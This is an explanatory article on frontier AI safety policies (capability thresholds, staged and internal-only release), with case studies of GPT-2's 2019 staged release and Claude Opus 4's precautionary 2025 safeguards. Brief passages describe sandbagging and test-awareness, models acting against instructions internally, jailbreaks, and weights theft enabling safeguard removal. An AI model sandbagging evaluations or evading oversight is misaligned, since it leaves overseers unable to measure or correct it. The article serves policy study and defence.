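# Capability thresholds, staged release and internal-only AI models

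## How a capability threshold decides who may use a model

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer is supposed to strengthen a model's safeguards or restrict who may use it. Developers set these thresholds in voluntary safety policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, the maker of the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

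Releasing or withholding a model can do harm. For example, a new model might be much better than its predecessor at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. If its developer releases it to everyone, it will immediately be able to help medical researchers, but also anyone who wants to grow a pathogen. If the developer withholds it, the researchers go without that help, the developer loses income, and a rival may release a similar model a month later. The developer has to choose before it knows who will use the model and for what.

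The policies cover only extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Separate rules cover fraud, harassment and other everyday misuse.

### From training to general release

Testing can begin during training. OpenAI tests an intermediate version of a model if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk even before release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff look for material gains in ability after each run of post-training, the later phase of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. The main safeguard at this stage is containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models under research in sandboxes, computing environments closed off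 from outside systems.

Before release, OpenAI's staff run automated evaluations on the laboratory model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, who compare the results with the thresholds. They can decide whether the model has crossed one or ask for a deeper study.

If OpenAI concludes that a model has reached its "High" capability level in biology, staff work out how the planned release could lead to harm, choose a safeguard against each route, and set a standard for the safeguard to meet. They might train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), have people review suspicious accounts, and check users' identities. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive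 has named, makes the decision.

Internal use, by the developer's own staff and systems, usually begins before any outsider has access. The concern is that an employee will abuse the model, or that the model will act against its instructions while it has access to the company's code and computers. Filters against malicious customers do little to prevent either, so at this stage OpenAI relies on tests of the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and on close monitoring of its behaviour.

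The developer can then grant restricted access, for example to biosecurity laboratories it has vetted. OpenAI's reasoning, which it calls "trust-based access", is that the model still has the dangerous ability, but the people who can reach it will not use it to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. Staged release means opening a model in steps like this, with checks between them.

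General release comes last, when the public or any paying customer can use the model. OpenAI publishes its test findings with each frontier release, and all three companies continue to monitor for misuse afterwards. A threshold decides who may use a model only indirectly, by determining which safeguards the developer needs. How widely the developer can release the model then depends on how well those safeguards work.

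### What a threshold describes and what an evaluation measures

A threshold describes something a person could do with the model, or something the model could do by itself. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it could meaningfully help "novices", people with a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches a similar threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

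Evaluators can't test this directly, because the test would involve helping novices build a weapon, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon: idea, acquisition, growth, formulation and release. They include questions such as how to fix a failing laboratory procedure, and they test whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order ingredients online. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model *may* have crossed the real threshold.

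A proxy test can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help someone in practice. A model might answer every written question but be of little use to a novice who handles equipment badly and contaminates the culture, or it might fail an artificial test but help a patient user who asks follow-up questions for weeks. To reduce these errors, OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, such as studies in a real laboratory or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The final finding is still a judgement based on all the evidence.

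Abilities that unfold over months are even harder to test. One condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because research has been automated. Measuring that requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without the automation. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind may judge whether its models have reached its own research thresholds partly by how much they speed up its work, because it reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

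Another source of error is weak elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. For example, if a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, evaluators who allow a single attempt record a success rate of 10 percent. An attacker who gives the same model twenty independent attempts, and can recognise a right answer, gets at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

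Refusals also make test scores understate a model's capability. A model trained to decline questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about them even if it could answer correctly, and a user who gets around the refusals can still get those answers. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

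Companies do not always reach this standard. Anthropic's page of policy changes includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, partly because rushed rounds had produced poorer elicitation.

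More capable models may also hold back in tests. OpenAI's framework addresses this as "sandbagging", a model's tendency to perform differently in a safety test than in real conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses a related limit of fixed tests, which is that models can be aware they are being tested. Better prompting does not obviously fix either problem, and OpenAI's fallback for sandbagging is to assume a high estimate of the model's true ability.

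### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Policies attach four different consequences to thresholds, and public discussion often runs them together.

- **More review.** The developer has to study the model further, report on it or bring in outside experts. Nothing stops its use in the meantime.
- **Stronger safeguards.** The developer may go ahead once it has specified protections in place.
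- **A delay.** The developer must stop, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds.
- **A bar on release.** The model stays inside the company because of what it can do, whatever protections surround it.

Most written thresholds call for stronger safeguards. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain seventeen thresholds, and for twelve the main consequence is a set of protections. Two others lead first to review. These are Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and Google DeepMind's for models capable of evading basic oversight. The remaining three are OpenAI's Critical levels, at which the company must halt further development, with no set end date, until it has specified adequate safeguards. None of the seventeen bars release. The wider field looks similar, judging by the common elements METR identifies, which include a commitment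 to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the matching protections are ready.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but that its April 2025 policy revision allowed the release of "high risk" models if the company took appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

Crossing a capability threshold delays a release if the required safeguards are not ready, but may cause no delay if they are. OpenAI expects most releases to need few protections beyond those it built for earlier models. The length of a restriction therefore depends heavily on engineering and on how much proof the company demands of itself. OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk, but it sets no numerical limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects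 that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair as far as the text goes, because two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether it passes. It applies about equally to Google DeepMind's standard, an "acceptable" level of risk.

### The three policies compared

A decision can only comply with or breach the version of a policy in force at the time. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first version to 18 December 2023, and version 2 replaced it in April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the policy again by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

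In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
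| Levels | High and Critical in each area | Four thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, misalignment, automated research | Critical levels in each area, plus lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for misalignment |
| Before internal use | High: security controls, and for cyber also safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No gate tied to a threshold. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks | Misuse areas: adequate security for the weights. Research and misalignment: also an acceptable remaining risk before high-risk internal use |
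| Before general release | High: safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber; security controls in all areas. Critical: the same halt | ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons; a published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable | An acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |

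ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of stronger protections. It includes classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft of the model.

The companies' frameworks have similar titles but do not all cover the same risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI made its first Critical finding in that area, for a model called Astra, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it judged that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm.

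The three companies differ most on internal use. OpenAI's framework can require it to stop work on a model it has never released. Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal uses of models that reach its research or misalignment levels, but it regards background checks and access restrictions as enough against misuse by its own staff. Anthropic's duties for internal models are mostly to report. OpenAI may move its checks even earlier, into training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). A framework to codify this was still in preparation.

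In all three cases, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it may do so. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision, and leadership can act without it. Anthropic needs the approval of its board and of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, when its case for release relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. All three policies leave some room for that kind of argument.

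These promises have begun to overlap with law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

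### Access that a developer can withdraw

A staged release assumes that the developer can still change course between the steps. Whether it can depends on where the model runs.

Most frontier models run on servers that the developer controls, so users send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, the developer can update its classifiers, close accounts, limit the model to vetted users or switch it off.

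Releasing a model's weights removes these options. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately. They can leave out the developer's classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can delete its own download page but can't recall the copies. Google DeepMind says it guards the weights of models at its critical levels because whoever obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous ability directly.

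Theft of a model's weights has the same result as deliberate release, which explains why OpenAI requires security controls at the High level while a model is still in development. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its evaluators should also test the model harder by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) as an attacker would. Releasing the weights of a model already on sale can require a new assessment. Google DeepMind leaves itself more latitude and may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, though it could not undo the release if that judgement proved wrong.

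A company that offers a model through its servers can cut off a user, but it cannot take back a working exploit or laboratory protocol that the user has already received. It also cannot erase what a rival has gained by training another model on its model's answers. Because withdrawing access only limits further harm, starting with a small group of users protects better than responding quickly to misuse in a large one.

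### Two meanings of "conservative"

Developers and their critics both describe policies as conservative, and the word covers two separate precautions.

Developers can set the threshold below the level of real danger. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer, measured by how far a model could be scaled up before it became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, after finding that its methods could not predict such distances with confidence. A buffer protects only when evaluators underestimate a model's ability by less than the size of the buffer,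 so its value depends on how well they have elicited that ability.

The other precaution is to place the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. Evaluators must then show that the model is safe enough, and a doubtful result counts against release. From October 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds, and in 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This rule does not require estimating the size of the error, but it becomes more burdensome as models improve, because a convincing case for safety gets harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could rule out one of its research thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 only with assessments "more subjective than we would like".

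At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model can go ahead if tests show no dangerous ability, but once it reaches a threshold, someone has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. These policies therefore depend heavily on the finding that a model is below the threshold, which is the finding that weak elicitation is most likely to get wrong. Anthropic's current policy asks for a "strong argument" for safety at each of its four thresholds, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to largely meet this recommendation but does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

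## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release without written thresholds

Staged release dates from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

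OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make it easier to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. These harms are far milder than the mass deaths that its later thresholds address. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described the decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds. OpenAI called it an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not commit to releasing anything more.

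### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherently, so OpenAI treated size as a rough guide to danger and released the smallest first.

| Date | Parameters | Share of the largest | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | Research paper; code for generating text |
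| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training data; a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | A report on release strategies; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million, usually rounded to 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector; an updated report |

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, after a February announcement that did not mention stages. It said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and study the effects of each release. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train a similar model.

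OpenAI justified the August release by citing minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications such as code completion and grammar correction, and what it had learned from outside researchers. But its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also reported that readers found the model's articles almost as convincing as real journalism, which made the company "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

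By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### What OpenAI did between the stages

OpenAI shared the larger models early with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that partners signed. Partners could not use the model commercially or pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit manuscripts to it 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block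 publication only on safety grounds.

This gave outsiders real access, but the company whose model they were assessing set the terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

OpenAI's staff also watched for misuse on public forums and on websites with a history of spreading disinformation. They sorted possible attackers into three groups by skill and resources. They found some people discussing misuse, most of whom had little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by the May release. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

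That finding may mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was of little use to spammers and propagandists, or that they used it unnoticed. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminal groups, the most capable potential attackers, were also the hardest to observe.

### Credibility and detection

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person picked the better outputs, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

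Their second study removed the human selection. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as ads. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away, and none indicated that they thought the story lacked a human author.

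OpenAI treated the 1.5-billion-parameter model's small gain over the 774-million-parameter model as a reason to release the larger model, but it had released the smaller one itself three months earlier. The largest model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter version, a statistically significant difference. A developer that compares each model only with its previous release can approve a large total increase in small steps. A maximum score set in February would have prevented this, but OpenAI had not set one.

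Detection was the main technical defence. OpenAI's first detector classified text by the words and word pairs it contained. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time, it correctly classified 88 percent of samples for the smallest model but only 74 percent for the largest. In November OpenAI released a better detector, built on a separate language model, RoBERTa, that detected text from the largest GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time.

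OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. The detector flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flags are wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about ten in eleven flags are right.

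An attacker could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, detection accuracy fell to 76 percent. The Middlebury team fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda that largely kept to each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it rarely mislabelled human writing, so even a few flags on one account could justify suspicion.

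These results hardly show that the defences were ready. OpenAI considered 95 percent too low for a detector used alone, and recommended combining the detector with human judgement, public education and account data, such as how many accounts share an IP address.

### The charge of publicity

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes the resulting wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release. It quotes the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the suspicion that OpenAI had withheld the model because a story about dangerous AI would win more coverage and make its safety work look more valuable.

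Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. Zachary Lipton discussed her accusation in a February 2019 blog post, a copy of which is on Zeus News. He thought OpenAI's concern might be sincere, but that the company had probably orchestrated the coverage, and he said it had a record of promoting immature work. He asked what withholding the model could achieve, since he expected any of tens of equally strong laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two.

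Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about impersonation and fake news and wanted to start a conversation about how to assess such risks. OpenAI also said it had never meant to suggest that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that it could not be sure the model was safe.

The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted attention, but a company trying to start a public debate would also want it, so the embargo does not show that the safety concern was a pretence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* recounts that commenters made the same comparison in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

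### Open research and the outsiders' copies

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was damaging their field's habit of sharing work. People in AI policy were mostly favourable, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had listed general risks without a rigorous assessment, and asked it to give academics the full model. OpenAI partly met this request in May, when it began sharing the larger versions with partners.

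In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. On this view, wide access to GPT-2 would make the public more sceptical. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

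The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never been so dependent on social media for the truth. The Cornell results give this reply some support, because readers who noticed errors often found reasons to believe the story anyway.

Replication by outsiders was a more practical problem. OpenAI acknowledged in February that others could reproduce GPT-2, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

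One replicator, a Munich student named Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. His model turned out to be considerably weaker than the original, but he wrote in an *Addendum* that someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model.

In August two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted existing code and used about $50,000 worth of computing time provided by Google. They released the weights because they reasoned that many others could also copy the model, and that such models were the best tools for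 detecting machine-written text.

After that, anyone determined to use a model of this size could download one. OpenAI had delayed such people by about six months, and withholding its own model for the last three months probably achieved little.

### No threshold and no rule for ending the restriction

OpenAI never described a level of ability that would have led it to withhold GPT-2. In May it listed seven factors behind its decision, including ease of use, demand for beneficial purposes and the likelihood of replication, but did not say how it weighed them. In August it said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but did not specify which findings or how much misuse. No evaluation had a pass mark, so no result could have obliged OpenAI to stop or to proceed.

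OpenAI ended the restriction after nine months on its own judgment. Replication by others had weakened the case for continuing. Revenue was not a direct factor, since OpenAI had no product on sale until 2020. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for "principled decision-making frameworks". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework four years later.

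Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still badly wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. In *GPT2 five years on*, which excerpts the same essay, Clark says he is still confident in one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor the progress and spread of AI.

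### From staged weights to paid access

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help fund its research, few organisations could afford to run such large models, and the company could respond more easily to misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI's view that it was "inherently safer" to use an API and "broaden access over time".

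OpenAI released GPT-2 to everyone in stages, starting with a weaker model, and could not take back any version it had published. For GPT-3, it let approved customers use the strong model first, and could later admit more customers or cut some off. It also now had a financial reason to admit more.

Other developers combined the two methods. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so the company could no longer control when the next stage began.

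A developer that ran a model on its own servers could also learn from how customers used it. With GPT-2, OpenAI had searched public forums for signs of abuse. After two years of selling access, OpenAI reported that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most".

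## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: acting as if a threshold had been crossed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, to all paying customers on 22 May 2025. It applied ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

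This is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic had a written threshold, tests with pass marks and a rule for doubtful results.

### The threshold and the tests

The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force at the launch, the comparison was between what people with basic technical training could do using the model and what they could do using the online resources of 2023. These people were assumed to have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise.

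Anthropic focused its evaluations on biology, where it expected the worst consequences, and relied on outside partners for the other weapons. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 reports seven biological evaluations for this threshold.

| Evaluation | Line for concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
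| Questioning by biosecurity experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% points to a crossing | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
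| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The planning trial came closest to measuring the threshold itself. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 percent.

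Claude Opus 4 therefore stayed slightly under the 2.8 line. With the control group at 25 percent, that line corresponds to a score of 70 percent. The Claude Opus 4 group averaged seven points less, with a margin of 13 points either way, according to Anthropic. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a fivefold gain, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control group's average.

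Other results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task, but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released with its ordinary safeguards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so those questions could no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors, even with Claude's help.

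### Why a doubtful result counted as a crossing

If Anthropic's staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, the company's policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A developer that waits for proof of danger would probably have called these results inconclusive and released the model as before. Anthropic expected that it might have to take this precaution for a substantial period, with models that it could not show to be either close to a threshold or sufficiently far below it.

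Anthropic judged that it could make the case that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but not that Claude Opus 4 was. This distinction was a judgement call, because Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, and the Sonnet 4 group in the planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change the outcome.

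After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to launch its next most advanced model under the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not it had shown that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice in running them. The written rule led to the same result. If the tests had been more reassuring, the rule would have allowed the weaker safeguards, but Anthropic had already chosen not to use them.

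### What the safeguards did

The main addition was a set of classifiers that could stop an answer partway through. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses and uses in between, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Experts had told Anthropic that a would-be attacker would need help with many steps over a long period. The classifiers therefore mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards on one question after another. They were not meant to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, searched past conversations for signs of others, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery.

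Early evidence of how well this worked was favourable but limited. In tests with simple harmful requests, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer that Claude Opus 4 had given on biology. Determined attackers are a harder test, and the reward programme and other trials had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had found fixes for them.

ASL-3 also included protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are large, the limit makes copying them slow, which gives security staff time to notice a theft. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes per second (both invented figures),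 copying them out would take about 28 hours.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy also excluded sophisticated insiders in general, defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders was not warranted because the dangers at this level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. But a single insider who leaked the weights could give that many people access to one, which weakens the argument.

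### A launch without a delay

Anthropic activated the safeguards at launch and reported no delay because of them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May, the day the model went on sale. The threshold changed what the model would answer and how Anthropic protected it, but not who could buy it.

Anthropic could do this because it had tested the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with outsiders trying to break them, before Claude Opus 4 was ready. Without that work, the policy would have required equally strong interim measures or a restriction on the model's deployment. The classifiers had modest drawbacks, using some extra computing for each request and blocking some harmless biology questions by mistake.

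The classification was provisional, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Instead they became standard. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, and in its July 2026 policy it promises to "maintain or improve" the protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the capability that the High level describes. It called the rating a precaution and launched the product with the matching safeguards, including refusal training, always-on monitors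 and a reward programme for jailbreaks. Paying subscribers began to get access the same day. When each company first acted, as a precaution, as if a biological threshold had been crossed, it added filtering and monitoring to the product and put it on general sale.

### The fixed margin that came before

Anthropic's first policy had handled uncertainty with a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. This is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute rose fourfold, and to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the real threshold.

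Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the warning line at 100, one-sixth of that. A model at 99 units passes, and training continues until the next test at 4 × 99 = 396 units, just under two-thirds of the way to the threshold. The model crosses the warning line on this second test, and Anthropic must stop training unless the stronger protections against theft are ready. The gap between 396 and 600 allows training to continue safely while the tests are under way.

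The calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly with effective compute. If a dangerous skill appeared suddenly at 300 units, the model would have it before the second test.

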